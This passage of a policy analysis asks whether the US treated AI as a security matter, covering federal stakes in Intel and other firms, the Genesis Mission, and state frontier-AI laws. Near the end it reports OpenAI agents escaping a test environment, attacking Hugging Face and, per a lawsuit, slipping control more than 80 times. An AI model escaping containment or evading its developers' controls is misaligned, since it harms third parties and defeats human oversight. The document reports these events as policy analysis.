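When Trump announced the Intel deal, he said he would make more like it. By the end of 2025, the government had made or agreed to several others, and they don't all have the same purpose.

| Company | What it does | What the government got | What it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel | Steel | A "golden share" with vetoes over decisions such as moving production abroad | Approval of a takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel |
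| MP Materials | Rare-earth mining and magnets | $400 million of preferred shares, held by the Pentagon | Cash, a guaranteed minimum price and a promise to buy magnets |
| Lithium Americas | Lithium mining | 5% of the company and 5% of its main project | Easier terms on a federal loan |
| Trilogy Metals | Copper and other minerals in Alaska | 10% of the company | About $36 million |
| xLight | Lasers for making advanced chips | A planned equity stake | Up to $150 million from the CHIPS Act |

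The MP Materials deal is better evidence of securitization than the Intel deal. China dominates rare earth processing and had restricted rare earth exports in spring 2025, and magnets made from these metals go into missiles and fighter jets. The Pentagon bought the stake and also promised to buy MP Materials' output, which gives the company a direct reason to produce more.

xLight is nearest to AI. It is a start-up that hopes to build a better light source for the machines that print the smallest features on chips, and its executive chairman is Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel before Tan. The Commerce Department signed a letter of intent in December 2025. If the laser works, it could reduce American dependence on foreign equipment, though that is years away and the sum is tiny next to Intel's.

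The government put no money into US Steel but got vetoes, whereas at Intel it acquired a large block of shares and agreed to vote with the board. The variety of these deals suggests that security was one motive among several, along with jobs, a return for taxpayers and Trump's liking for state capitalism, in which a government acts as an owner in private business.

### Does owning part of Intel give the government any control over AI models?

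The stake gives the US government very little insight into frontier AI development or control over it. Intel mostly makes central processors, the general-purpose chips that run alongside the specialised chips that do most AI training. Developers have trained most frontier models on chips that Nvidia or Google designed and TSMC made. Intel benefits from the AI boom, and its data centre and AI revenue rose 78% year on year to $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a company that sells a processor to a data centre doesn't learn what the customer trains on it, and can't delay a model's release.

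Because the government has promised to vote with Intel's board, its stake would give it little influence over AI even if Intel had a larger role in the industry. If the government urgently needed Intel's chips, it could use the Defense Production Act to put its orders first, without owning any shares. To find out who was training a dangerous model, it would need something like the reporting duty in Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked seven months before the government took the stake. Export licences also give the government more influence than shares do, because they determine which foreign developers can buy the best chips.

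Trump has been able to influence a chip company without owning any of it. In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his private life, one of which involved a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump publicly called for his return on a Sunday, and that the board reinstated him the next day after "input from senior U.S. government officials". Officials had spent the weekend planning and offered the company assurances, according to *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026).

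Trump said that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, and that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. He also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls. In 2025 he had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Tan, resign over alleged ties to China, then dropped the demand when Intel gave the government shares. In Huang's case, he treated losing a successful chief executive as the greater danger to the country.

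## Does the Genesis Mission make the national laboratories a home for frontier AI?

Owning part of Intel gave the US government almost no influence over AI models, but the government has its own supercomputers and scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories. On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort to connect them through a single AI platform. If the government wanted to build frontier AI itself, it would probably do so at these laboratories, but so far they have mostly used models that companies built.

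### Seventeen laboratories and two kinds of work

Several of the national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Three of the 17 (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) still design and maintain nuclear weapons for the NNSA. Most of the others do open science. Argonne and Oak Ridge, for example, let outside researchers apply for time on their supercomputers and publish what they find.

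The weapons laboratories also do civilian research. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories lead 13 of the mission's projects, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. A programme that covers all 17 laboratories can therefore fairly be described as either science or defence.

AI companies were working with the laboratories before the Genesis Mission. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. *U.S. DOE Expands Genesis Mission With New Partnerships* (2025) describes OpenAI as already deploying models there that December. OpenAI supplied a finished model for Venado, while the government provided the computer and security. The NNSA had also tested Anthropic's models for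 nuclear risks, and Biden had ordered a pilot study of frontier-scale training at the laboratories.

### What Trump ordered

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) tells the energy secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform. It would bring together:

- the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- scientific data from the government, companies and open sources, plus synthetic data from simulations
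- AI models trained for particular sciences
- AI agents that can explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work
- robotic laboratories and manufacturing equipment

Suppose a chemist wants a better battery material. An AI agent could propose candidates, test them in simulations on a supercomputer and send the best ones to a robotic laboratory, which would make and measure them. The results would then help train the next version of the model.

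The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", meaning large models for fields such as chemistry or biology. A frontier model is general-purpose, so the department could carry out the order without building one. But the platform must support "large-scale model training", which leaves open the option of training one.

Trump also required the platform to follow the government's rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside partners face "uniform and stringent" controls on access to data and models, and anyone who wants to use the platform has to pass the "highest standards of vetting". These rules restrict who can use the platform, but they don't classify research that laboratories would previously have published, so they are weak evidence of securitization on the test of secrecy.

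The order is evidence against securitization on the test of authority. The energy secretary runs the mission, the president's science adviser provides general leadership, and neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies have a special role. The mission's annual report goes to the president through the science adviser and the budget office, whereas NSM-25 required US AISI to report its findings through the national security adviser.

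Trump framed the Genesis Mission in more martial terms, describing a "race for global technology dominance" and calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But he named no enemy, and the order states seven times that some part of the work depends on funding from Congress. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion today, and most members of Congress who voted to fund it did not know what the money was for.

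| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing resources available |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data securely |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" on at least one challenge |
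| One year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president |

### What the companies promised

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) names the first partners, announced on 18 December:

- **AI developers:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **Chip companies:** AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel and Nvidia
- **Cloud and hardware companies:** Amazon Web Services, Armada, CoreWeave, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and Oracle
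- **Software and consulting companies:** Accenture, DrivenData and Palantir
- **Companies using AI for science and engineering:** Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus and Radical AI
- **A non-profit that runs prize competitions:** XPRIZE

All four companies with Pentagon awards were on the list of partners. The partners signed memoranda of understanding, which are seldom binding. The Department of Energy described the partners as "interested in collaborating" and announced no sums or deadlines for them.

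Some of the companies made more specific offers. *U.S. DOE Expands Genesis Mission With New Partnerships* reports that Google DeepMind would give laboratory scientists early access to several tools, including its AI co-scientist and AlphaGenome, a model for studying DNA. Amazon Web Services promised to spend up to $50 billion on AI infrastructure for the government as a whole, not just the laboratories.

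The commitments grew in 2026 through a new Genesis Mission Consortium. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in promised support, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. According to Wilkinson (2026), 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million.

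Anthropic also contributed, although in February Trump had told every federal agency to stop using its products. The Energy Department was willing to accept Anthropic's help, which fits poorly with the Pentagon's claim that the company was a threat to national security.

### Could the laboratories train a frontier model?

The department has ordered several large machines for AI.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Status |
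|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD | Open in November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Expected in the first half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | No delivery date in the 2025 announcement |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned |

The figures for the Argonne machines come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, and the dates from ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. NNSA (2026) describes the plans for Los Alamos, which will use Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for mostly unclassified research. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, calls Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, so Equinox had presumably not opened by then.

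Solstice is the only one of these machines whose published size is close to that of a frontier developer's cluster. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives the two Argonne machines a combined 2,200 "AI exaflops", or 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second, but warns against comparing this figure with standard supercomputer rankings. Those rankings use high-precision arithmetic, while the advertised figure works out to 2 × 10^16 operations per second per chip, which a Blackwell chip can reach only with very low-precision arithmetic.

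At the 16-bit precision common in training, a Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Solstice's theoretical capacity would then be:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 = 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second

Large training runs typically achieve around 40% of a computer's theoretical speed, which for Solstice would be 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, Solstice would reach Biden's old reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025. Solstice could perform that many in about two months.

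The laboratories could therefore have enough computing power to train a model like the best ones of 2025, if Solstice is finished and no other project needs it for two months. But xAI had a cluster of about 200,000 chips in 2025. Most of them were from the generation before Blackwell and had about 40% of a Blackwell chip's speed, so the cluster was nearly as powerful as Solstice will be.

Companies have since planned far more. In September 2025 OpenAI said its planned Stargate data centres came to nearly 7 gigawatts. In October Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Solstice would need about 0.2 gigawatts, assuming roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. That is less than a fifth of the capacity in Anthropic's deal and about 3% of OpenAI's plan.

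The laboratories also have less money to spend on models. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department's first awards, worth $320 million, included $30 million for Argonne to develop AI models. OpenAI's chief executive has said that GPT-4, which the company finished training in 2022, cost more than $100 million.

The platform's design suggests the department expects to rely on companies for general-purpose models. One of its main features, a "Model Access Gateway", lets researchers choose a company's frontier model and start using it immediately, with "No waiting on procurement", according to the promotional video quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026).

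There is one sign of a bigger ambition, the Genesis Open Models Initiative. It began on 7 August 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), an overview the department has since updated. Bennet (2026) reports in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that the department asked researchers and companies for advice on the initiative. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a successful initiative would make the government a developer of AI models without giving it exclusive control over them.

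### Did the 270-day demonstration happen?

The department showed the platform to the public on 22 July 2026, 30 days before the deadline. FedScoop reports that the audience in Washington watched a pre-recorded video after several delays, and that some people felt let down. The video showed researchers accessing models, simulation agents and laboratory data. A single sign-on would let them use resources at different institutions. Doing so had been both an administrative and a technical problem.

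Whether this met the deadline depends on how strictly one reads the order. Trump had told the department to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability on at least one scientific challenge, and a video of the software is not quite such a demonstration. The department does not seem to have formally declared that the platform had reached that capability.

A better candidate had come from the weapons laboratories a month earlier. NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its staff designed with AI and supercomputers and made partly by 3D printing. In May they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an army site in Utah. The NNSA said it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to produce than with traditional manufacturing, and called it the "first tangible demonstration" of the platform.

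That description gives the mission a little too much credit. The designers used Venado and El Capitan, two supercomputers that were running before Trump signed the order, and finished before the department had shown anyone the shared software. The NNSA might well have built Aires Tide without the Genesis Mission. Still, the first physical product that officials credited to the mission came from the nuclear weapons complex.

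### Who received the money, and what did they do with it?

In March 2026 the department offered $293 million to teams working on more than 20 challenges, as the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) describes. It chose the first 278 projects in July and had allocated about $250 million to them. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) breaks them down by the type of organisation in charge:

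| Lead organisation | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 60% |
| National laboratories | 87 | 31% |
| Companies | 19 | 7% |
| Non-profits | 4 | 1% |

The largest project was a three-year, $60 million effort to make nuclear facilities faster and cheaper to build and run. In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million. According to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), they include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures, and chips that can survive in space. These awards brought the first year's total to 297 projects.

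These are mostly promises of research, since few teams had time to discover anything by November. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which will be hard to verify. The Energy Department was still working out how to measure success when lawmakers questioned Darío Gil, its official in charge of the mission, according to FedScoop.

The mission's wider budget is less clear. In February 2026 Gil declined to tell reporters what the mission would cost (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026). In July the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies (Smith, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, 2026). Some of that may be money the agencies would have spent on research anyway, because Trump ordered them to align their existing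 AI programmes with the mission.

Critics told Axios that the administration's research goals were hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputed claims that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission.

Congress has been cautious about funding the mission. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reports that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. In November a Senate committee proposed capping mission-related work across three offices at about $467.8 million, or 39% of that request. Gil said the mission was "limited by funding" and argued for more on behalf of "the American economy".

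Congress is the most important audience here because it can refuse to fund the mission. Its response is evidence against securitization, though lawmakers often cut a president's budget request for reasons unrelated to how they see the threat. Gil's argument is stronger evidence, because if the administration wanted Congress to treat the mission as a matter of national survival, the official asking for the money would presumably have said so.

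### Science, subsidy or a state project?

Gil describes the mission as science policy. He complained in February that coverage of it was "overly centric on the AI", when the point was what AI could do for science and engineering. The choice of projects supports his description, since universities lead most of them and few have an obvious military use.

A sceptic might instead call the Genesis Mission a subsidy to the AI industry. Companies led only 19 of the first projects, but they made up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, more than any other type. The department also required large teams to have a private partner. It buys chips from Nvidia and AMD, the two companies that have promised the consortium the most.

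On paper, though, the companies are giving more than they get. They have committed about $2.5 billion, roughly six times the $409 million in project awards from July and October. This comparison makes them look more generous than they are, because computing credits cost a company less to supply than their face value, and scientists who learn to work with one company's model may keep paying for it. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes companies as contributing in the hope of future revenue.

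The data may be worth more to AI companies than the awards. The White House calls the government's scientific datasets the largest such collection in the world, and AI developers need good data that competitors don't have. The order requires the energy secretary to set policies on data use and on who owns the resulting inventions. If those policies let companies train commercial models on the data cheaply, the case for calling the mission a subsidy would be much stronger.

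The third possibility is that Genesis will become the base for a state AI project. The department is connecting its computers, vetting users and learning to run company models on classified systems, all of which such a project would need. In December 2025 it also asked companies about "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". But the government could not yet build a competitive frontier model this way, and it has spread most of the awards across universities rather than concentrating them on one big model.

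The mission could do harm even without a frontier model, because a specialised biology model could help somebody design a pathogen. Biden's reporting rules had a lower computing threshold for biological models for this reason. Trump's order covers the security of the platform in some detail but doesn't require anybody to test its models for dangerous abilities. LawAI, a research organisation that works on AI and law, saw the order as a chance to modernise the oversight of dual-use research. Lawmakers have also asked Gil about AI agents without proper limits and about adversaries copying the mission's models.

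### The Manhattan Project that Congress did not create

In November 2024, a year before Trump signed the order, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something much closer to a state AI project. Its annual report recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that would match or exceed people in every kind of thinking.

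| | Commission's proposal (2024) | Genesis Mission (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get AGI before China | Speed up science and engineering |
| Who would create it | Congress | The president, by executive order |
| Who would do most of the work | AI, cloud and data centre companies | Laboratories and universities, with companies as partners |
| Money | Multiyear contracts, with new funding | Whatever Congress appropriates each year |
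| Special powers | The Pentagon's highest priority rating for AI supplies | None |

The DX priority rating comes from the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so a chipmaker might have had to delay orders from commercial customers. A rival, a race for survival and a compulsory claim on private industry would together have been strong evidence of securitization. However, the proposal was a securitizing move and no more, because the commission can only advise Congress, and Congress did not create the programme.

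In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also argued against such a project on security grounds. They warned that China would notice it and might sabotage it, because no state would want to let a rival reach superintelligence first. That risk is smaller for the Genesis Mission as it stands, since a shared platform for fusion and battery research gives China much less reason to sabotage it.

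Trump borrowed the commission's comparison but left out its goal and powers. A later president could add the goal by rewriting the order, and could seek a DX rating without a new law. Building AGI at the laboratories would still require Congress to fund far more chips, and many of the best AI researchers to leave companies that pay much more than the government.

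## Do state AI laws and the fight over federal preemption point the other way?

Congress never created the Manhattan Project for AI that its advisers had proposed, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to let the states keep regulating AI. California and New York later passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws are the strongest evidence against the view that the US securitized AI in this period. State legislators debated, weakened and passed them in the usual way, and assigned enforcement to civilian officials.

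Trump spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI, partly by invoking competition with China. The dispute was over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

### What California requires

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to Newsom about the bill, calling the dangers it was meant to address "hypothetical". Newsom signed Wiener's milder follow-up, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

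The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's revoked reporting duty. Most of its requirements apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer has to:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors
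- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and their results
- send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

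Each company writes its own framework, but a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks state law. California can therefore enforce promises that used to be voluntary. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments for its latest models, including on loss of control, despite having committed to do so.

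SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose jobs deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must give them monthly updates on any investigation.

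The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For the smallest company that counts as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Detection is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations.

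### New York and Illinois follow

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, offered legislators a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53 in place of their own RAISE Act, and that they negotiated a few stronger measures back in. She signed the act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws.

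Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents a marked departure from California's law, although New York adopted some of California's main definitions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

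| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model | Safety plans and transparency reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | Protection for employees who handle safety risks | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
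| Who receives incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The New York office can also write detailed rules, and large developers help fund the office. An office with its own income and rule-making power can keep up with the technology more easily than a legislature can.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This restored the audit requirement from SB 1047 that California and New York had dropped. With auditors able to examine a company's records, the state would depend less on whistleblowers.

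### The security element in the state laws

These laws are not free of security concerns. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
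- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 set a harm threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

California's choice of an emergency office, Cal OES, to receive incident reports also hints at securitization. Companies file the reports through a portal on the website of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and Cal OES has a Homeland Security Division. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will get only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

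However, this is weak evidence of securitization on the tests of authority and secrecy. The emergency office answers to a civilian governor, and companies did not have to give California these reports before SB 53. New York moved in the opposite direction. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* reports that the 2026 amendments transferred oversight from the state's homeland security division to the financial regulator.

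The framing also focuses more on risks than on enemies. California's legislators wrote that catastrophe could come from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and their remedy was disclosure. This approach is close to what Corry called the politics of risk.

### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025, before either state law existed, the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws and set no federal safety rules in exchange.

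Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass with a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican in charge of this part of the bill, therefore tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. A state that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Cruz then negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians from harmful uses of AI. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later and proposed removing the moratorium from the bill.

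The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the preemption provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted for removal once his compromise had collapsed, so senators who voted that way did not necessarily want states to regulate frontier models. Still, supporters of preemption could not assemble a majority, even with the president's party in control of both chambers.

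Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn, seeking to add preemption to the annual defence authorisation bill. They gave up in early December for lack of support. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often use it for measures that could not pass alone. Choosing it is therefore better evidence of tactics than of a belief that state AI laws endangered the armed forces, which makes it weak evidence of securitization.

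### Trump's order of December 2025

On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they interfered with interstate commerce, conflicted with federal rules or were otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining broadband money, and federal agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would preempt state rules but leave some subjects, such as child safety, to the states.

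Trump used an order to pursue something Congress had twice declined to give him, which is some evidence of securitization on the test of exceptional legal powers. But he used no emergency statute and still asked Congress for a law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the order does not itself preempt anything, and that any challenge to a state law would need further action by an agency or court.

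The threat to funding may have discouraged some states, but New York signed the RAISE Act the following week. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) describes New York and California as setting the de facto safety rules for American frontier developers.

Companies could also challenge state laws themselves, as xAI did in late December 2025 when it sued over a separate California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. By contrast, the civil-liberties group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

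### China and the cost of compliance

Trump made the argument about China most directly, writing on social media in November 2025 that China would easily catch up with the US in AI if companies had to follow 50 sets of state rules. His December order also described a race with adversaries. This is a securitizing move because it presents ordinary state lawmaking as a risk the country cannot take while a rival is catching up. Unusually, the move was meant to justify less government control over a dangerous technology.

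Technology companies and investors put more weight on the cost of compliance. They argue that differing state laws force companies to hire lawyers instead of engineers, and that start-ups suffer most. Trump's order makes the same complaint and adds the claim that some states were making developers build ideological bias into their models. Neither argument depends on a foreign threat, and both would fit an ordinary programme of deregulation.

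Neither the China argument nor the cost argument works very well against SB 53. The bill notes that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the extra work is modest and seems unlikely to decide a race with China. The law also affects few start-ups, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At typical efficiency, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would need about 28 million hours to perform that many. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the training run would cost more than $80 million.

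The patchwork argument is stronger once several states have laws, because a company may have to meet a 72-hour deadline in one state and a 15-day deadline in another. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. SB 53 also lets the emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one ever exists. Colorado's broader law on discrimination by AI systems, which Trump singled out in his order, is a better target for complaints about cost.

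### The federal bills of 2026

By 2026, members of Congress were offering federal oversight in exchange for preemption. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill to put CAISI into law, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

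The draft was a much better offer than the 2025 moratorium, since it would have replaced state rules with regular checks on the biggest developers. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

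Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was before Congress by July. Restrepo (2026) says in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. In September, the US still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

The industry's position had also shifted. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had declined to support until Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the company calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wanted a national law with compulsory safety standards and a way to pause development. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that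 some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

Federal preemption was still unsettled in December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel that month where a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate debated it.

### SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack

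OpenAI had made its request after an embarrassing failure of the state's law. In July 2026, agents running on its experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, though it looked like the sort of event that incident reporting was for. Jonathan Snow, of the emergency office's Homeland Security Division, told state lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

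Arnold and Llerena explain why. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had bypassed restrictions, but it was debatable whether they had deceived anybody. The higher risk of catastrophe was even harder to establish, because the attack caused no injuries and little financial damage.

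Under the rule, companies therefore have to report an incident only once they know what it means, although the purpose of a report is to help officials find that out. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time, so he is not a neutral judge, but the bill's audits might at least have given outsiders an earlier view of OpenAI's testing.

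OpenAI also wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. That would close much of the gap, but companies would still decide which incidents qualified.

### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was able to act against OpenAI without SB 53. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, he opened an investigation and about a month later subpoenaed the company for details of its models' security. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

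The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before their hacking attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it from Hugging Face. Attorney General Bonta also states that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by supplying mostly public material and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these claims.

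Bonta's framing is almost the reverse of a securitizing move. He describes a serious danger but asks an ordinary court to deal with it under ordinary statutes. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies", calls the attack a foreseeable result of careless testing, and argues that AI developers have the same duty as any business to work safely and within the law.

Republican attorneys general are also part of this campaign. Florida's James Uthmeier had already sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users, including children (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After the Hugging Face attack, Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday joined a coalition that demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency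 From OpenAI*).

### How far can states make up for federal changes?

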